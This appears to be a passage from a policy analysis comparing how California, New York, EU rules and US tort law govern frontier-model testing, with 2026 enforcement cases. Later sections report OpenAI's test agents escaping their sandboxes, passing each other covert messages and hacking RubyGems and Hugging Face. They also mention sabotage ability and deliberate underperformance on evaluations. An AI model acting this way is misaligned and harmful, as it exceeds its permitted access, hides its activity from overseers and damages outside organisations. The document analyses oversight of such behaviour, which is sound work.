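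Delaying a release can easily cost more than that. The same company earns about $960 million a week. If skipping a test let it release a model a week early, and the model raised that week's revenue by 1%, the company would gain almost $10 million. The fine is probably large enough to get a company to publish a report or file a form on time, since doing so costs little, but it is much too small to make a company that cares only about money hold back an important model.

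A company has other reasons to comply. A lawsuit by the Attorney General could bring internal emails and test records into court, and a finding that the company misled people about catastrophic risk could drive away customers and investors. Employees who report a violation have legal protection. A publicly known violation would also help legislators who want to bring back audits in California or the old ban in New York. The largest developers also sell their models in Europe, where the law sets stricter requirements for testing.

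These laws don't stop a company from reducing its legal risk by promising less. It could replace "we will test every model" with "we will test models where appropriate", publish the change within 30 days, and cite flexibility as the reason. New York's office might object that the new wording isn't detailed enough. In California, the company's main risk would be the public's reaction to its explanation.

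## What does EU law require?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer (the Act says "provider") of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it under standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. Unlike in California, a company can't avoid this duty by promising less in its safety framework. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks of developing, selling and using the model, report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

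Standardised protocols for testing frontier models hardly existed when the duty took effect in August 2025. That month the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, reported that capability evaluations lacked technical standards, which could lead outside assessors to design their studies inconsistently. Article 55 alone therefore doesn't specify how many tries a company should give a model or whether it should remove the model's refusals first, and the detail comes from the Code of Practice.

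Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted the safety and security chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, can judge signatories by the Code. The Code states that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the AI Act.

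### The cycle before release

Signatories run light tests, such as automated question sets, at trigger points throughout a model's life. They must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the EU market.

The company first identifies the risks. The Code names four that every signatory must consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or more damaging
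- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do

The company must look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. This requirement goes well beyond what companies promised in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025.

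For each risk, the company then gathers background information, tests the model, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". Some of the testing has to be open-ended, so that testers might find abilities they weren't looking for.

Next, the company compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk. For the four named risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The company also has to leave a safety margin. For example, if a tier begins at 60% on some test and the model scores 52%, but the testers think a determined attacker could raise its score by ten points, the model should count as having reached the tier.

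If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only once it judges the risk acceptable. This resembles the ban on risky releases that California and New York abandoned, except that the company decides how much risk is acceptable. A company that sets a lax limit could follow every step and still release a dangerous model, but it would have to defend that limit in writing to a regulator.

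That defence goes into a Model Report, which the AI Office must receive by the time the model reaches the market. The company can redact it only where national security law requires. The report must explain how testers drew out the model's abilities and how the model's scores compare with any human results. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Reed and colleagues found gaps on all these points in the 2025 system cards.

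The company must also state which foreseeable conditions would overturn its conclusion that the risks are acceptable. Because Anthropic has signed the Code, the AI Office may already have the answer Mowshowitz wanted about Mythos 5.2.

A company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months.

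### What the Code expects of a test

Appendix 3 of the Code sets the quality standard for the tests in the full assessment. A result must be accurate for the conditions of the test, so a company needs to run the test enough times, keep the test questions out of the training data, and have someone read the transcripts for faults. The result must also be a fair guide to what would happen outside the test. A company that uses a simulated network should therefore record how that network differs from a real one. Other people should also be able to get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

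When eliciting a model's capabilities, testers must at least match the attackers in the company's own risk scenarios. If a scenario involves criminals who retrain the model and connect it to hacking tools, the testers have to do something similar. The evaluations that Anthropic ran in 2024 without taking the best of several answers would probably fall short of this standard, because an attacker can easily ask more than once. Testers must also match how customers will use the model, so a product that will run commands on a computer needs testing with that ability. They must also minimise the chance that the model deceives them, for example by underperforming on purpose.

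Evaluators, whether staff or outsiders, need "adequate access" to the model. Where appropriate, this includes the version with the fewest safeguards, the model's written reasoning, and technical details such as its activations (the values it computes internally while processing a request) and logits (the raw scores used to choose each word). The company may weigh such access against the risk of a leak. It should also give evaluators relevant information, such as the system prompt, training data and earlier results.

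The Code describes suitable evaluators as people with, for example, a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. They need enough computing power to run long tests and repeat them, and engineers who can spot software bugs or refusals that lower scores. They also need enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

Independent external evaluators must also test the model for each systemic risk. Evaluators are independent if they don't depend on the company financially or operationally and reach their conclusions free of its control. One of two exceptions applies when a company searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find anyone qualified. The company may then proceed without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

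The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on up-to-date benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen and know of no other change that would materially increase the risk.

A company applies this exception one risk at a time. Cyber scores rose clearly from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2, so it would be hard to argue that the two are similarly safe for cyber offence. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology, and might qualify for that risk if its scores were no higher. The earlier model must have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published. This requirement should make it harder to reach a much more dangerous model through a series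 of exempted models, each slightly riskier than the last, though the Code doesn't explicitly say whether an exempted model can serve as the next point of comparison.

### Firm words and flexible ones

The Code's strictest requirements concern documentation and deadlines. A company can't provide three samples instead of five, or submit a heavily redacted Model Report. It must also use external evaluators unless one of the two exceptions applies.

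Most of the other requirements depend on the words "appropriate" and "adequate". The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which leaves companies plenty of room to argue about what they must do. The Code introduces even the 20 business days with "for example", so a company could defend a shorter period for a simple automated test.

Model evaluations must be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology. This is a higher standard than "best practice", which is what the providers themselves accept as best. A company therefore can't defend a weak test merely by pointing out that its competitors use the same one. However, the Code doesn't prescribe a particular benchmark or passing score, so the company and the AI Office could disagree about what counted as the forefront at the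 time of the test. The AI Office would need experts who could argue this.

### Companies that did not sign

Meta declined to sign the Code, but Article 55 of the EU AI Act still applies to Meta, so it must show the Commission that its own measures are adequate. If Meta instead complied with a European harmonised standard, it would be presumed under the Act to meet the duties the standard covers.

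In guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, the Commission suggests that a non-signatory compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. The Commission also warns that a non-signatory may face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works. So the Code remains the standard of comparison even for a company that rejected it. By not signing, Meta does gain some freedom to defend a method that the Code doesn't mention, and it hasn't committed in advance to the Code's rules on outside evaluators.

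### Incidents

The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections | 15 days |

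The reporting deadline runs from when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved in an incident. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that.

A case from May 2026 showed how uncertain the duty is. OpenAI's agents got into RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. The site suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said the agents had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to collect public information. Independent researchers made the episode public in September and alleged that the agents had also tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm that allegation.

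A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent no formal report of one security incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI had reported another, the July attack on Hugging Face. Euractiv infers that the company may read "serious incident" narrowly, and notes that the AI Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

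A regulator should probably hear about a four-day disruption at a site many programmers rely on, whatever the agents intended, but the Code's deadlines don't guarantee that. The deadlines depend on what the company knows, so a company that monitors its agents poorly may get more time to report than one that monitors them well.

### Fines and other powers

Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose fines for intentional or negligent breaches, for misleading answers to a formal request, and for refusing to give the Commission access to a model. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. The maximum for a single violation in California equals only minutes of revenue. The Commission would have to set a fine in proportion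 to the breach, so the fine for a late report would be far below the maximum. But a company could no longer assume that skipping an important test is cheaper than delaying a release by a week.

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and restrict access to it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported on these powers when they took effect. In extreme cases, the Commission can have a model withdrawn or recalled, which could cost a company with many European customers more than the fine.

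### Enforcement since August 2026

The enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. A package called the Digital Omnibus had by then amended other parts of the Act, but it did not postpone this date. The European Commission's *Article 53* page marks the changes. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers with systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55. The office expected companies to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser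 to support model testing.

The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The evaluation unit therefore has little more than one person per company, though only some companies make models powerful enough to need close examination. The safety questions covered how companies secure their models, whether they allow independent external testing, and how they monitor them after release, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

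The Commission's tone hardened in September as more incidents came to light. Its spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes mentioning this power in connection with specific incidents as new. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays Euronews' account that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

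These investigations may settle how far the Act reaches. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers the incidents because they happened during testing, and the same argument arises over internal use. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Even if the Commission is right, the power to withdraw a model from the market does little about a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also reply that it had shut the model down and moved to another. He suggested that regulators specify what they could demand instead, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company fixes the problem.

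Draft procedural rules would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. Any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a limit of ten years. New frontier models now replace old ones within weeks, so a fine might concern a model that nobody has used for most of a decade. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* on November 30 that companies still decided how, when and what to report after such incidents.

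### One release under both laws

Suppose a large developer that has signed the Code plans to release a model in Europe and California on Monday, March 1, 2027. The model is clearly better at hacking than its predecessor but no better at biology.

To give outside cyber evaluators 20 business days, the company should let them start by February 1. If it doesn't know of any qualified evaluators, it would have to open a public call lasting 20 business days by January 4. These dates don't account for public holidays. For biology, the company may be able to rely on the assessment of the earlier model. The full Model Report is due on March 1, or March 22 if the company sends an interim version first.

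SB 53 sets none of those dates. The two regimes also differ on what the company has to do:

| Subject | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | The company must assess it | Not a listed risk |
| Elicitation | Testers match the attackers in the company's scenarios | No set standard |
| Outside evaluators | Required for cyber, perhaps not for biology | The company discloses how far it used them |
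| Release decision | Only if the company finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin | The company follows its own framework |
| Evidence for the regulator | Detailed Model Report with random samples from the tests | No equivalent; the company publishes a summary |
| After release | Free access for some independent evaluators, including to a version with few safeguards | No equivalent |
| Stolen weights, nobody hurt | Report within five days | No report required |

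The Code also protects the evaluators who get free access after release. If they follow certain rules, the company must not retaliate against them and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

California has stricter rules on public disclosure. Its law requires the company to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments by March 1. Under the Code, the company must publish a summary of its Model Report only if, and to the extent, necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office would know far more about the model than any Californian agency, but a European customer who wanted to read about the tests on release day might have to rely on the report written for California.

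## Can a developer be held to its own safety framework?

California can penalise a large frontier developer that breaks its own safety framework, but by early December 2026 the state had announced no such penalty. The closest thing to a test case came in February, when the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' promises, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released five weeks after SB 53 took effect.

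### What the framework required of GPT-5.3-Codex

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the company's first to reach "high" for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution and had safeguards ready against misuse by customers. The dispute is about safeguards against the model itself misbehaving while OpenAI's staff use it.

According to the Midas Project, the framework requires those safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives a narrower reading, under which they are necessary only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The card calls the framework's wording "ambiguous". Several passages in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bear on the question:

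| Passage | Content | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards listed for High cyber ability | Safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy | Midas Project |
| Risks listed for High cyber ability | A model could get around sandboxes or monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI |
| Entry on long-range autonomy | A safeguards report on misalignment if a model is High in any tracked category, listed as a "potential response" | Unclear |
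| Appendix on misalignment | Lack of autonomous ability is one claim the company can use to show that its safeguards are sufficient | Midas Project |

The Midas Project has the better reading of the text. The strongest evidence is the appendix, which lists a lack of autonomy as a way of meeting the requirement. There would be no reason to list it if a lack of autonomy removed the requirement. Under this reading, OpenAI could still have argued that the model lacked autonomy, but it would have had to do so in a report to its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's reading doesn't require a report.

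OpenAI's reading makes practical sense, because a model that loses track of its plan after an hour probably can't sabotage a research programme, however good it is at hacking. The framework also describes its lists of safeguards as "guidelines", though the entry in question begins with the word "require". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

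Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its evidence was weak. The company acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. It told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated that ability on those proxies and that internal experts agreed.

The other results in the system card are mixed. The model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. But it completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, up from 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model was better at sabotage than earlier models. Apollo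 cautioned that such gains could weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do, which was the kind of argument OpenAI was making.

Hacking ability and long-range autonomy also overlap. The framework gives a cyberattack without human direction as an example of long-range autonomy, and OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate a cyberattack from start to finish. The company added safeguards because it was unsure about the model's hacking ability, yet it treated its uncertainty about the model's autonomy as a reason not to add safeguards for that ability. This difference in treatment is harder to defend than OpenAI's reading of the framework's text.

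OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact. It concedes in the system card that this monitoring would be inadequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI has come close to admitting a breach.

### Can a system card amend a framework?

OpenAI presented its note in the system card as a clarification of what it had always meant, and promised to make the point more explicit in future versions of the framework. If the note was only a clarification, the old text still applied, and a court would have to decide what that text meant. The court might give little weight to an explanation published on the day of the release. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but no court has decided whether to treat a safety framework, which isn't a contract, the same way.

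If the note materially changed the framework, OpenAI had 30 days under SB 53, until March 7, to publish the modified framework with a justification. A paragraph in a system card doesn't meet that requirement, and OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An amendment made on release day also couldn't excuse earlier internal use of the model, because only the old wording existed then.

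A system card can therefore help explain a framework, but it shouldn't be able to change one. Otherwise a company could release a model without meeting a requirement and use the model's system card to remove that requirement.

OpenAI's belief in its own reading may give it a partial defence. SB 53's ban on misleading claims exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which could protect OpenAI's statement that it complied. But the exemption doesn't cover the separate duty to follow the framework.

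In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex since. In September it subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of later incidents, including the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the state is monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. The state's lawsuit in November accused OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies, but the first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

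### Did an unreleased model reach "Critical"?

The July attack raised a more serious question about the same framework. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 High in cybersecurity, but if either model was Critical, the framework required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

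A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the models met the definition on a plain reading. He told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...*, that the models had worked independently over a weekend, tried different ways into Hugging Face and combined several previously unknown flaws. Calvin also thought the unreleased model appeared to meet the definition. But Johnston acknowledged that the phrase "all severity levels" might require a more serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

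The critics' case is weak on the first definition, because one attack can't show that a model is able to break into many critical systems. It is stronger on the second, which a single attack could satisfy if Hugging Face was a "hardened" target and the strategy was "novel", but the framework defines neither word. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents also used login credentials that other organisations had left publicly exposed. Finding exposed credentials takes less skill than finding an unknown flaw.

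OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical and instead promised a technical report. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High but could not rule out Critical for Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack. Later that month, OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. On September 1, OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical and called it the first model to receive that designation, which implies that the research model had not received it.

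In August, OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls but continued smaller-scale work. It restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on August 28, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical.

It is hard to say whether this satisfied the promise to halt. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet "a Critical standard", and the framework doesn't contain that standard. Its appendix describes safeguards only for High models. OpenAI therefore had to write the standard while the lack of one was holding up its most capable model. The company had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on August 18 it was still promising to do so.

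The attack also weakened the defence OpenAI gave in February, that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need the disputed safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston pointed out that the models in the July attack clearly had such autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI could reply that a test isn't "large-scale internal deployment", another term the framework leaves undefined. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its monitoring before the attack didn't cover every training run and test in which models used tools.

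### Which framework is binding?

Even if the critics were right about the July models, OpenAI might not have broken SB 53. In May it had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and named that as its framework under California law. The document's top cyber tier has almost the same definition as Critical, but different consequences. The section on safety mitigations provides for "appropriate" measures and rules out deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but it contains no promise to halt development.

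The promise to halt development is still in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". A company that breaks such a public promise might have made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. But this would be harder to prove than a violation of a rule in its legal framework.

Anthropic also has two documents: a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to satisfy SB 53 shortly before the law took effect, and the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, which it kept as a voluntary commitment. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay for the Midas Project, Gallagher criticises the compliance framework for defining risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them.

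In September, after OpenAI had written a separate legal framework, the Midas Project alleged three more violations (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The new framework sets out tiers for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, and treats manipulation as a fourth risk. OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The company replied that it was confident that it had complied, and that the Preparedness Framework, which it had used to assess these models, remained the foundation of its approach.

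This allegation is weaker than it first appears because OpenAI's document provides for estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which leaves the company some room not to assign them. OpenAI could also have assigned tiers without publishing them. The complaint about loss of control is more serious. The Preparedness Framework has no such category, while SB 53 lists a model evading control as a catastrophic risk and requires a summary of the company's risk assessments at release. OpenAI could argue that its published alignment tests cover loss of control under another name.

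### Why vague promises are safer

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in 2025. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company said the framework's two thresholds lead to "specific operational commitments". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the blog AI Lab Watch, objected that the framework rarely specifies how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

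To see why this matters, consider two promises a company might make about internal use of a model that is good at hacking:

- **Checkable:** "Before more than 100 employees use the model, we will turn on a monitor that can block its actions in real time, and we will publish the date."
- **Not checkable:** "We will apply appropriate safeguards to large-scale internal use."

If more than 100 people at OpenAI used GPT-5.3-Codex, monitoring them after the fact would clearly have broken the first promise, but it would be very hard to prove that it broke the second. SB 53 allows either kind of promise, so a company that makes the first kind takes on legal risk that a competitor with a vaguer promise avoids.

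xAI's experience in 2025 shows how easily outsiders can check a precise promise. A week after the company published its 50% limit on lying in the MASK benchmark, Gallagher notes, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI explained that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. That may or may not be a good excuse, but anyone could see that the company needed one.

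To judge whether a company has followed a vaguer rule, outsiders need evidence that only the company has. Google's rule on reassessing updated models, for example, depends on what counts as "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that the earlier model's evaluations applied, then said it had also carried out additional evaluations. It didn't publish the additional evaluations with the update, so outsiders couldn't check whether they were adequate.

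Outside investigators may also see only part of the evidence. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine the Hugging Face attack, and they published a 91-page analysis. But the company asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The state has more power to demand documents, but in its complaint it accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

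### Can the law stop companies from weakening their promises?

Companies have rewritten important promises before. Until April 2025, OpenAI's policy was not to release any model above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). The new version allowed the release of models rated "high" risk if they had adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its main commitment to pause development. SB 53 wouldn't have prevented either change, but it now requires a company that makes such a change in its legal framework to publish the new text and justify it. That gives critics and legislators something to dispute, and the state can seek a penalty if the justification is misleading about catastrophic risk.

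There are also good reasons to let companies revise their frameworks. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that AI is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards, and companies' own precise rules can become outdated too. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI then built a version with newer flaws, partly because the model might have seen the old ones in training. A threshold tied to a score on the original test could not distinguish Astra from a more capable successor.

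A strict rule can also distort the testing it depends on, because a company has a reason to doubt a test result that could force it to stop work. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting otherwise could force a costly slowdown. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

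These arguments are stronger against fixed scores than against precise promises in general. A company can commit to a procedure that doesn't depend on any benchmark. OpenAI could have promised that whenever it couldn't rule out long-range autonomy in a High model, it would write a safeguards report before staff used the model widely, and publish the report's date. That rule would have remained usable through several generations of cyber tests and settled most of the February dispute.

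## What can courts demand under general law?

A developer that keeps every promise in its safety framework can still lose a lawsuit over the way it tested a model. The laws on negligence, product liability, deceptive business practices and public nuisance apply to AI companies as they do to railways and drug makers. None of these laws specifies which safety tests a company must run, and a judge or jury decides afterwards whether what the company did was good enough. The California Attorney General's Office told developers in *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* that they can face liability under tort law (the law of civil wrongs) when AI causes harm, particularly if someone used it negligently.

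California sued OpenAI under two of these rules on November 16, 2026, over an attack that the company's AI agents carried out while it was testing them. As of early December, the suit's claims were still unproven allegations.

### Reasonable care and what it costs

To win a negligence case, an injured person must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than was reasonable, and that this caused their injury. Disputes about testing mostly concern how much care was reasonable.

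The best-known answer comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge carrying government flour, which broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and the court had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). If B is less than P × L, skipping the precaution is negligent. Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

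Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so their value depends on how far they lower the probability of harm. Suppose a test costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion loss from 2% to 1%. The expected loss falls from $20 million to $10 million, so the company should run the test. If a second $5 million test would only cut the chance from 1% to 0.8%, the expected loss would fall by just $2 million, and a careful company could skip it. The loss includes harm to people outside the company, so a company that counts only its own losses will test too little.

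However, a test reduces the risk only if the company acts on bad results. If the test would detect the danger half the time, and managers would act on half of those warnings, the chance of disaster falls from 2% to 1.5%. The expected saving is then $5 million, no more than the test costs.

Nobody can measure these probabilities well for a frontier model. California juries normally decide what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation, without calculating anything from the formula. The formula is still useful for organising the argument, especially if the company's emails contain an estimate of the risk.

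A company also can't win just by showing that its competitors test the same way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio to pick up the storm warnings, and most tug owners didn't supply radios. Judge Hand still held the owners liable, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. Industry custom is still evidence of what is reasonable, so a developer that tests less than its competitors is in a worse position than one that matches them.

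Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the developer can argue that the criminal would have used another model, or that a better test would have changed nothing. California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

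### Defects, misleading claims and public nuisance

Product liability doesn't always require proof of carelessness. In California, a plaintiff can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger, and its test results can show what it knew when it sold the product.

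Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a private suit that claims negligence, defective design and failure to warn. The plaintiff alleges that OpenAI called her report about a dangerous user "extremely serious and troubling" and then did nothing. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a "product", though in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot proceed. Product liability fits accidents during testing poorly, since the company hasn't yet sold the model.

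Under the law on deceptive business practices, courts compare what a company said with what it did. California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" practices. To prove the fraudulent kind, the state has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, but it doesn't need to prove intent or find a customer who relied on the claim. The statute covers any misleading business claim about safety, whereas SB 53's ban covers only claims about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework.

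A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as a road or clean water. A court can order whoever is responsible to end it. Governments have tried to apply nuisance law to products, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid ruling against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law didn't cover the sale of lawful products. That objection seems weaker for a testing accident, because a company whose test agents break into other people's computers is more like a factory that leaks chemicals than a shop that sells them.

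### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. Each agent worked in a sandbox that was supposed to cut it off from the internet and from other agents.

The isolation had already failed in May, when agents in training found a way to leave one another messages in an internal system for software packages, and some reached the internet. In early July their activity crashed that system. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the messages. The company then resumed testing, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board.

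Agents that were stuck on their tasks then looked for help outside OpenAI. From July 11 to 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The agents also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

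Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked the platform, as a worried customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate. On July 20 it realised that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

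METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, then investigated the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to beSpacific's copy of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), under the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

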